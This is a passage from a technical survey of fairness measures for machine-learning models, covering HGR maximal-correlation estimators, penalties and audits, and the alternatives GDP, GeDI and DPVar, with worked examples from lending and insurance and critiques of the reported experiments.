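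Training needs a higher polynomial degree than measurement does. Giuliani notes that a model trained with a penalty may shift the dependence into a form the estimator cannot detect instead of removing it, and so uses degree 5 in all the experiments. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. For example, approval rate could follow a sixth-degree curve in age that falls to 29% at some ages, reaches 100% for the youngest and oldest applicants, and is uncorrelated with every polynomial in age up to degree 5. The penalty would be zero, although the true HGR would be 0.28.

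### Tests on patterns with known functions

The synthetic tests used eleven patterns, including a line, a parabola, a step, a sine curve and a circle, each with about 1,000 points. Giuliani added Gaussian noise at 16 levels, from none to three times the spread of the pattern, and repeated each case with ten draws of the noise and ten seeds for the algorithm. The reference value was the Pearson correlation after transforming the variables with the functions that fit the noise-free pattern, such as squaring both variables for the circle.

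The density estimate of Mary and colleagues was too low on most patterns, even without noise. This is consistent with blurring, since at 1,000 points Silverman's bandwidth alone lowers a Gaussian correlation of 1 to about 0.91. RDC came close to the two-polynomial estimate and ran 10 to 100 times faster. The neural estimate was often the highest, and on the circle it exceeded the reference value.

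An estimate can exceed the reference without overfitting, because the functions that are best without noise may not be best with it. For the step with noise as large as the signal, the reference is 0.71, but a smooth S-shaped function of the noisy variable reaches 0.74. In a second, more convincing experiment, Giuliani applied the functions that each method had learned on one dataset, without refitting, to nine new datasets with the same pattern and fresh noise. The neural networks' advantage on the circle disappeared. Plots of their functions show irregular swings in some regions, while the polynomials were unstable almost only at the edges of the range, which for a lender are the youngest and oldest applicants.

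The two-polynomial estimate was close to the reference on every pattern except y = sin(x²), where the neural networks did better, including on fresh data. Giuliani and Lombardi suspect that degree 5 was too low. That seems unlikely if x runs from −1 to 1, as the thesis describes, because x² and sin(x²) have a correlation of 0.998 over that range and degree 2 would be enough. Either the test used a wider range or something else went wrong.

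In their test with 30 random seeds, the polynomial estimate was identical every time, while the neural estimate varied even more than the RDC estimate. A repeatable estimate can still be wrong, as in the table of degrees above.

In *SHGR*, Stocksieker and Pommeret attribute part of the neural estimators' overestimation to extreme values. Even when f and g must have mean 0 and variance 1, a network can give one person a huge value in both, which pushes the Pearson correlation towards 1. They compute the correlation on the ranks of f and g instead, which limits any one person's influence. On noise-free patterns, their estimate matched the reference values about as well as ACE's did.

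Their test suite also checks whether an estimator returns zero for independent variables. This check matters most for an audit, and Giuliani's eleven patterns do not include it. But Stocksieker and Pommeret set any correlation that fails a significance test to zero. That rule would improve any estimator's results on independent data, so a fair comparison has to apply it to all of them. The test would also find too many correlations significant if it used the data that f and g were fitted to, because it assumes that the functions were not chosen to make the correlation high.

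### Holding HGR under a limit

To hold HGR under a limit τ without trying several values of λ, Giuliani and Lombardi put the limit into the loss:

prediction loss + λ × max(0, HGR(Ŷ, S) − τ).

The second term is zero when HGR is at most τ. Each training step adjusts the model to lower the loss, then raises λ if HGR is above τ.

They tested three penalties this way, one using two polynomials, one using a single polynomial, and one using the two neural networks of Grari and colleagues. All polynomials had degree 5, and the output was the score or predicted value. The sensitive attribute was income when predicting child poverty in census tracts, the percentage of white residents when predicting violent crime, and age when predicting income on Adult. The table gives averages over five validation splits, with performance measured by AUC on Adult and by R², the share of variance that the predictions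 explain, on the other datasets.

| Data and limit | Penalty | R² or AUC | HGR, by the penalty's own estimator | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 0.4 | none | 0.69 | – | 32 s |
| | two polynomials | 0.20 | 0.36 | 70 s |
| | one polynomial | 0.22 | 0.36 | 38 s |
| | neural | 0.19 | 0.35 | 88 s |
| Crime, 0.3 | none | 0.52 | – | 6 s |
| | two polynomials | 0.27 | 0.37 | 39 s |
| | one polynomial | 0.27 | 0.36 | 12 s |
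| | neural | 0.28 | 0.46 | 60 s |
| Adult, 0.2 | none | 0.91 | – | 15 s |
| | two polynomials | 0.88 | 0.19 | 57 s |
| | one polynomial | 0.87 | 0.20 | 22 s |
| | neural | 0.88 | 0.20 | 73 s |

Most of the large loss of R² on Census comes from the limit, not from the estimators. Suppose income and child poverty have a correlation of 0.8, so that income accounts for 64% of the variance, and the other inputs can explain another 5%. An unrestricted model then has an R² of 0.69, like the real network. If the prediction's correlation with income can be at most 0.4, the best possible R² is about 0.28. At 0.36, the level the networks reached, it is 0.25. The networks ended slightly below the limit, perhaps because λ can rise in this scheme but never fall.

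On the crime data, the limit held in training, with HGR between 0.28 and 0.30, but not on new communities. The network without a penalty had an R² of 1.00 in training and 0.52 in validation, so it had memorised its training data, and a limit on memorised predictions does not guarantee much about predictions for new communities. The validation values also vary by 0.07 to 0.10 between splits, about as much as the gap between the neural penalty's 0.46 and the other two penalties' values.

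That gap may not reflect a difference between the models, because each HGR in the table comes from the estimator used as the penalty, and the neural estimator tends to overfit on small samples. Giuliani and Lombardi say that a direct comparison is impossible without the true HGR, but they could have compared the models by applying all three estimators to each one.

Giuliani's thesis also reports the difference in average predictions between two groups defined by a related yes-or-no attribute, which none of the penalties used. On Census, where the attribute was above-average unemployment, the difference fell from 0.19 to 0.10 or 0.11. On the crime data, where it was race, the difference fell from 0.26 to 0.08. On Adult, where it was never having married, the difference fell only from 0.29 to 0.23, so limiting dependence on age left most of the disparity by marital status. The three penalties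 gave results within 0.01 of each other on every dataset. With nothing else to separate them, the one-polynomial penalty is the sensible default because it added only 6 or 7 seconds to training.

### Comparisons with other penalties

Two studies from late 2025 compare an HGR penalty with other kinds of method. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* proposes penalizing the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between two groups' score distributions p and q. This divergence is −log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)], which is zero when p and q are identical. An appendix compares this penalty with a neural HGR penalty and two others on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Values are percentages, with gaps in percentage points, and the first row comes from the paper's main experiment.

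| Penalty | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 90.8 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| HGR, neural | 80.1 | 84.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3 | 85.4 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 85.4 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 90.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The paper calls Cauchy–Schwarz the most balanced choice. Mutual information, the penalty that Kamishima and colleagues introduced in 2012, gives the smallest gap in demographic parity, which all four penalties target. Cauchy–Schwarz has the best results in the other three columns. HGR does worse than Cauchy–Schwarz in all four, the reverse of the 2019 result in which Baharlouei and colleagues found that an HGR penalty lost less accuracy than its rivals.

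One row per method is weak evidence, though, because each penalty's balance between accuracy and fairness depends on λ. The HGR model might have compared well at another λ. According to the paper, all the penalties were tuned in the same way, but it lists 15 values tried for Cauchy–Schwarz and none for HGR.

The paper's results for its own penalty are also inconsistent. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, one test on Adult gives an accuracy of 84.7% and another gives 24.8%, which is about the accuracy of predicting a high income for everyone. At the paper's recommended width of 10, the parity gap is 20.3 points, larger than with no penalty. I would not rank HGR against Cauchy–Schwarz on this evidence.

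Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, add no penalty to the loss. They work with kernel features of the inputs and repeat two steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the sensitive attribute from the features.
2. Remove from the features the direction that this regression used.

After enough rounds, the features carry little information about the attribute, and an ordinary kernel regression can then predict the outcome from them. The paper compares this method with the density-based penalty of Mary and colleagues and the HSIC penalty of Pérez-Suay and colleagues, plotting mean absolute error against HGR and two other unfairness measures over five splits.

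The results differed by dataset. On the crime data, with the percentage of Black residents as the attribute, the HGR and HSIC penalties did better than the projection when the target HGR was low, but the projection was slightly ahead when the correction was weaker. On incomes in Montana, with age as the attribute, the projection with support vector regression was generally the best, and the HGR penalty did worse even when unfairness was measured by HGR. On commuting times, most methods were no better than predicting the average for everyone, so little can be learned about fairness from that dataset.

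Störck and colleagues searched for good settings for the kernel methods but used the original paper's layout for the HGR network on every dataset. They tried a larger network, which was no better. On the two Montana datasets they used λ values up to 0.05, while Mary and colleagues had gone up to 64 on the crime data. The scales of the losses may differ, but the results for the HGR penalty might have been different over a wider range of λ.

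### Making a reported HGR reproducible

Suppose an auditor reports an HGR of 0.25 between a lender's yes-or-no decisions and age, from 200 applicants. A reader needs to know which estimator was used to interpret this number. With a degree-3 polynomial estimate, fewer than 1 in 100 random shuffles of the ages would reach 0.25, so there is very probably a real dependence. With an estimate from sorting ages into 21 bands, about 9 in 10 shuffles would exceed 0.25, so it is no evidence of dependence.

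The auditor has to name the estimator and its settings, which may be the polynomial degrees, the bandwidth and grid, the network layout and training steps, or the number of random features. If the estimator uses random numbers, the auditor should also report the seed or, better, the spread over several seeds. The report should include the sample size and a shuffled baseline to show how much of the value could be noise, and should say whether the output is a score, a decision or a sampled label.

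Using held-out data makes the result depend less on the choice of estimator. The auditor fits f and g on half the records and computes their correlation on the other half, as Giuliani did with the synthetic patterns. If the output and the attribute are independent, this correlation averages zero at any degree. If they are dependent, it tends to be too low, because functions fitted on half the data are not quite the best ones. The ordinary estimate tends to be too high, so the auditor can publish both. Neither estimate can detect a dependence that the chosen functions cannot represent, such as the sixth-degree curve above, but the auditor can look for one by repeating the measurement with a different kind of estimator.

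To compare two models, the auditor should apply the same estimator with the same settings to both, on the same held-out people.

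## 2022 to 2026: full independence or equal averages

An HGR of zero requires the whole distribution of the output to be the same at every value of the sensitive attribute. Since 2022, several papers have argued that some uses need less, and have targeted mean parity, under which the average output E[Ŷ | S = s] is the same for every s. *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) lists mean parity, which it calls "demographic parity in expectation", alongside full independence.

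Suppose three insurers each have equal numbers of younger and older drivers and charge these premiums:

| Insurer | Younger drivers | Older drivers | Difference in averages | HGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €600 | €400 | €200 | 1 |
| B | €402 | €400 | €2 | 1 |
| C | half €300, half €500 | €400 | €0 | 1 |

HGR is 1 in all three cases because anyone who sees the premium knows the driver's age group. Most people would call insurer A's prices the least fair, and many would see no problem with insurer B's.

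### Spread and scale

Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, raise both points. They also object that HGR overfits samples, a problem every estimator has to limit. Insurer C illustrates their objection about spread. HGR rises when the output varies more at some ages than at others, even if the average is the same at every age. The wider spread may come from another characteristic that correlates with age and raises no ethical concern, and HGR cannot distinguish this from a difference in averages.

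Insurers A and B illustrate the objection about scale. HGR stays the same under any recoding of the premium, as Rényi required, so it does not reflect that one difference is a hundred times the other. The example exaggerates the problem, because real premiums vary for many reasons besides age. If premiums have a standard deviation of €100 within each group, a €2 difference gives an HGR of about 0.01 and a €200 difference gives at least 0.71. The objection holds in full only when the difference between groups and the variation within them shrink in proportion. For example, a €2 difference with a standard deviation of €1 has the same HGR as a €200 difference with a standard deviation of €100.

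### Generalized demographic parity

*Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, a 2022 conference paper, had already proposed a measure based on averages, but for a different reason. It objected that HGR is expensive to compute and that its estimates have no accuracy guarantee. Write m(s) for the average output at attribute value s and m̄ for the overall average. Generalized demographic parity, or GDP, is

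GDP = E[ |m(S) − m̄| ],

the average distance between the two. For the lender with three groups and approval rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, it is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.09.

With two groups, GDP equals 2p(1 − p) times the difference between their averages, where p is one group's share of the population. This is half the difference when the groups are the same size. If one group makes up 1% of the population and its approval rate is 20 points lower than the other's, GDP is only about 0.004. Like HGR, GDP can therefore be small even when a small group faces a large disparity.

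For exact ages, the paper estimates m(s) as a weighted average of everyone's output, with more weight on people whose age is close to s. If m is smooth, a sample a thousand times larger cuts the expected squared error by a factor of about 250, compared with 100 for age bands. With 200 applicants and 50 grid ages, the method takes 10,000 kernel evaluations, while the density-based χ² penalty of Mary and colleagues takes 500,000.

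The paper compared a GDP penalty with that χ² penalty and with an adversary. The GDP penalty gave the best trade-off on the Adult data with age as the attribute, on Communities and Crime, and on two samples from a Slovak social network. On Adult, its accuracy was more than one point higher than that of the other methods when GDP was below 0.02. But GDP was also the measure of fairness, so the method that minimised it had an advantage. The results do not show how much the outputs still depended on the sensitive attribute in other ways.

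The paper also shows that GDP is at most the best adversary's utility, if the attribute lies between 0 and 1 and utility is 1 minus absolute error. This bound is true but uninformative, because an adversary that always guesses 0.5 has a utility of at least 0.5, and GDP can never exceed 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. The bound therefore does not guarantee that lowering the adversary's utility lowers GDP.

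GDP's main practical limit is the number of attributes it can handle, because its estimator evaluates m on a grid. The 2022 experiments used at most two attributes together. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) calculated in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* that a grid for ten attributes with 18 values each would need 3.57 trillion points.

### Generalized Disparate Impact

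Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi's own measure, Generalized Disparate Impact or GeDI, works as follows:

1. Choose some functions of the attribute, such as age, age² and age³.
2. Fit the output to a weighted sum of these functions by ordinary least squares.
3. Add up the absolute values of the weights.

With age alone, GeDI is the absolute slope of the regression line, |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S). Unlike HGR, it applies no function to the output, so it keeps the output's units and a difference in spread alone does not raise it. If younger drivers are coded 1 and older drivers 0, GeDI is €200 for insurer A, €2 for insurer B and €0 for insurer C.

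For a two-valued attribute this matches an existing index, the Disparate Impact Discrimination Index, which adds up the distances between each group's average and the overall average. If one group has share p and the averages differ by Δ, the distances are (1 − p)Δ and pΔ, which sum to Δ. The regression slope on a 0/1 code is also Δ. (For yes-or-no outputs, the index counts both labels and comes to 2Δ.)

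A lender can also limit each weight separately. For example, it could allow premiums to rise with age only in a straight line, which is easy to explain to customers.

With more than one function, however, GeDI adds quantities in different units, euros per year and euros per year squared. Suppose ages run from 20 to 80 and the insurer measures them from 50. One premium rises by €0.50 per year of age, a total of €30. Another is lowest at 50 and rises by €0.10 times the squared distance from 50, so it is €90 higher at 20 and at 80. With age in years, GeDI is 0.5 for the first premium and 0.1 for the second. With age in decades, it is 5 and 10. Which premium looks less fair therefore depends on the unit of age, a problem that HGR and GDP do not have.

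Giuliani and colleagues limited GeDI during training to 20% of the value that a straight line in the attribute gives on the original data. The table compares a neural network trained with and without a penalty for exceeding this limit. Results are on held-out data over five splits, with performance measured by R² for crime and accuracy for Adult. For the continuous attributes, GeDI uses powers up to the fifth.

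| Outcome and attribute | Performance, without → with penalty | Relative GeDI, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, race (two values) | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.97 → 0.24 |
| Adult income, sex | 0.83 → 0.84 | 1.03 → 0.17 |
| Crime, share of Black residents | 0.58 → 0.45 | 1.78 → 0.98 |
| Adult income, age | 0.83 → 0.83 | 4.12 → 0.93 |

The penalty came close to the 0.20 limit for two-valued attributes but far exceeded it for continuous ones. On the crime data, relative GeDI was 0.21 in training but 0.98 on new communities, so the fitted curve did not generalise. On Adult, with age as the sensitive attribute, it was 0.91 even in training.

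The paper concludes that unpenalised models add to the discrimination already in the data when the attribute is continuous, but its figures cast doubt on this. A random forest on Adult reproduced the training labels with an accuracy of 1.00, so its GeDI should equal that of the labels and its relative GeDI should be 1. The table reports 3.40, probably because it divides a fifth-degree GeDI for the model by a first-degree GeDI for the data.

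Across all the trained models, GeDI and the density-based HGR tended to rise together, but with wide scatter. This is expected, because both measures capture differences in averages but treat other forms of dependence differently.

### DPVar

Petrulionyte and colleagues penalise the variance of the average output across attribute values:

DPVar = Var(E[Ŷ | S]).

DPVar is zero exactly when mean parity holds, and it does not depend on how the attribute is coded. For two groups of equal size, it is the square of half the difference between their averages, so it is 10,000 squared euros for insurer A, 1 for insurer B and 0 for insurer C.

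DPVar has a simple relation to HGR. HGR² is the largest share of variance that the attribute explains in any function of the output. The output itself is one such function, and the attribute explains a share DPVar / Var(Ŷ) of its variance. Therefore

DPVar / Var(Ŷ) ≤ HGR².

The square root of the left side is the correlation ratio, which Rényi rejected because it can be zero for dependent variables. GDP is at most √DPVar, since an average absolute deviation never exceeds the standard deviation. If premiums have a standard deviation of €100 and an HGR of 0.1 with age, √DPVar and GDP are both at most €10. No such limit holds in the other direction, because Insurer C has a DPVar of 0 and an HGR of 1.

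Training minimises the mean squared prediction error plus α × DPVar, where α plays the role of λ. The average output at each attribute value changes as the model learns, so a second network has to keep estimating it. One round of the main method, called FBO, goes as follows:

1. Fit the network h on one half of the training data to predict the model's output from the attributes. With squared error, the best h(s) is the average output at s.
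2. Compute μ, the average of h over the other half.
3. Compute the gradient of the prediction error on that other half.
4. Add the penalty's gradient, which for each person in the first half is proportional to 2α(h(s) − μ).
5. Move the model's parameters one step against the total gradient.

If 25-year-olds pay €500 on average and everyone together pays €420, step 4 pushes every 25-year-old's premium down with the same force, whether that person pays €300 or €700, so the differences among 25-year-olds can remain. A second version, ITD, uses a few extra fitting steps for h and differentiates through them, which takes more time and memory.

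In an artificial test, one input shifts the average outcome along a curve in the sensitive attributes, and the other has an average of zero but a spread that depends on them. The second input accounts for about 83% of the outcome's variance. A mean-parity model should give up only the first input and keep the second, whereas an HGR penalty would discourage use of both. FBO followed the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range.

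The rival methods did badly on this test mostly because of how it was set up. The curve has no linear correlation with the attributes, so penalties on linear dependence could not detect it. For GDP, the paper reduced the attributes to the two combinations with the largest variance. By my calculation, the only variable that shifts the average lies in the third combination, which this step discards.

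The larger benchmark started from 105 public regression tasks and kept 21. In each dataset, between 3 and 20 numerical columns that correlated with the outcome and with other inputs stood in for sensitive attributes. The selection rules also required that removing the influence of these columns reduce accuracy somewhat. For each of 11 random seeds and three limits on DPVar, the winner was the method with the lowest test error among those that met the limit on validation data. ITD won most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the tight and loose limits and narrowly lost second place to GDP at the middle one. FBO and ITD had half as many labels for learning the outcome, since they reserved the other half for fitting h.

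On Communities and Crime, the sensitive attribute was a profile of ten percentages covering race, age, foreign birth and limited English. FBO, ITD and the HSIC penalty of Pérez-Suay and colleagues had the lowest errors over most of the range, while GDP was competitive only when the limit on DPVar was loose. The HSIC result weakens the case for the new method, because this version of HSIC dates from 2017, has an exact solution, and trained in 0.58 seconds, compared with 9.4 for FBO and 47 for ITD.

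The paper's argument that full independence reduces accuracy when averages are already equal is sound in principle, but its baselines did not include an HGR penalty, so its experiments do not measure how much accuracy such a penalty would have lost.

### Equal averages leave thresholds uncontrolled

For yes-or-no decisions the two criteria are equivalent, because equal averages already imply independence, as *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) notes. DPVar / Var(Ŷ) then equals HGR². The dispute concerns scores, prices and other outputs with more than two values.

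The main objection to mean parity for scores is that lenders apply thresholds to them. Two groups that both average 0.55 can still have approval rates of 100% and 50%, as in the earlier example.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, trained networks on real data with a penalty on the difference in average scores. On Adult with race as the attribute, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Gap in average score | Gap in decisions |
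|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.5% | 20.0 points | 19.3 points |
| Penalty on the average gap | 85.3% | 0.8 points | 14.2 points |
| Adversary | 80.0% | 1.6 points | 3.9 points |

The penalty almost eliminated the gap in average scores but left about three quarters of the gap in decisions. The adversary removed most of both gaps but lowered accuracy by more than five points. On a much larger census dataset, also with race as the attribute, the same penalty did narrow the decision gap substantially, from 9.6 to 3.1 points, and cut the average gap from 7.5 to 1.7.

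Han and colleagues propose two measures of the whole distribution. The first is the area between the two groups' density curves. Like HGR, it does not change under recoding, so it has the same problem with scale. The second is the area between their cumulative curves, which equals the gap in approval rates averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This area is 0.35 for the two groups that both average 0.55.

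The area between two groups' cumulative curves avoids both objections to HGR while keeping independence as the criterion, since it is zero only if the groups' distributions are identical. A trivial difference gives a trivial value. For premiums, the area is in euros, and it is €200, €2 and €100 for the three insurers. But it compares pairs of groups, so it does not apply directly to exact ages.

### A score, a price and a ranking

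If different people will apply different thresholds to a score, it needs to be fully independent of the sensitive attribute, because a low HGR for the score limits the gap at every threshold. If the lender knows the thresholds in advance, a weaker constraint is enough. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires equality only at chosen points, such as the median or the approval rate at a given threshold. Adding more points brings the requirement closer to full independence.

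Prices have no threshold, because each customer pays the amount itself. Mean parity fits better here, and DPVar or GDP gives a result in money that a regulator can judge. Mean parity is incomplete, though, if high prices do particular harm. For example, Insurer C charges half of its younger drivers €500, and a driver who cannot afford that is not helped by others paying only €300.

For a ranking, such as a shortlist of the top 10% of candidates, only the order matters, so it is an advantage that HGR does not depend on the scale of the scores. With two equal groups and an HGR of 0.1 between score and group, the bound on group rates keeps each group's chance of reaching the top 10% between 7% and 13%. If only the average scores are equal, one group could fill the whole shortlist.

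Prices and scores can also be made fully independent of an attribute that has a few categories. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits the best predictor for each group, then converts each person's prediction to a rank within the group. Everyone with the same rank gets the same output. For squared error, that output is the average of the groups' values at that rank, weighted by group size. If the 80th percentile is €700 for younger drivers and €500 for older ones, and the groups are the same size, drivers at that percentile in both groups pay €600. The order within each group stays the same. But the method needs each person's group at prediction time, so an insurer that may not use gender cannot apply it to gender.

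### Whether parity is the right goal

The older objection that parity ignores real differences in repayment applies to HGR and mean parity alike. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, compare three requirements:

- independence, which is demographic parity of the score;
- separation, which is equalized odds;
- sufficiency, under which people with the same score have the same rate of favourable outcomes in every group.

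When the true rates differ, no score meets both independence and sufficiency. A score that meets both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome, and only a perfect predictor meets both separation and sufficiency.

Independence conflicts with sufficiency even when it is relaxed to mean parity, which only requires equal average scores. Suppose 80% of men and 70% of women repay, and the score is calibrated for each sex, meaning, for example, that 70% of the men and 70% of the women who score 0.7 repay. The average score must then be 0.8 for men and 0.7 for women, so the lender cannot have both calibrated scores and mean parity.

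Calibration also makes the HGR between a score and a two-valued attribute at least as large as the HGR between the outcome and that attribute. A calibrated score varies no more than the outcome it predicts, but its group averages differ exactly as much as the groups' true rates, so the attribute explains at least as large a share of the variance in the score as in the outcome. In the example, with equal groups, this lower bound is about 0.115. On Adult, where 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, it is about 0.21, so a score with an HGR of 0.05 on those data cannot be calibrated.

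The conflict grows with the difference between the groups' true rates. Suppose the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default, for men and women alike. This satisfies equalized odds, but the overall approval rates are 70% for men and 65% for women. The 5-point gap is the 10-point difference in repayment between men and women multiplied by the 50-point difference in approval between those who would repay and those who would default. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this is the smallest possible gap for equally informative decisions with equal error rates.

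Defenders of parity can cite the point made by Zafar and colleagues that recorded outcomes may be biased, though it applies better to past hiring decisions than to repayment, which a lender observes directly. They can also argue that parity can be a policy aim in its own right. *CAFP* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust finished models, accepts that exact parity may ignore legitimate predictive differences but defends it where compliance or equity requires it, for example in loans and scholarships. Someone who defends parity this way already accepts some loss of accuracy, so pointing out the loss does not refute the argument.

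Supporters of mean parity give a more limited defence. Petrulionyte and colleagues use the example of job recommendations, where groups may differ in how much they value remote work or a short commute. Equal average salaries across groups would prevent one group from systematically seeing worse-paid jobs, while still letting recommendations follow those preferences. The example shows that parity need not erase every difference between groups, but it does not address the objection that their averages may legitimately differ.

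Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that the choice of criterion depends on the setting, and suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice. An auditor can use HGR for either criterion, computing it on everyone for selection rates or separately for each true outcome for error rates.
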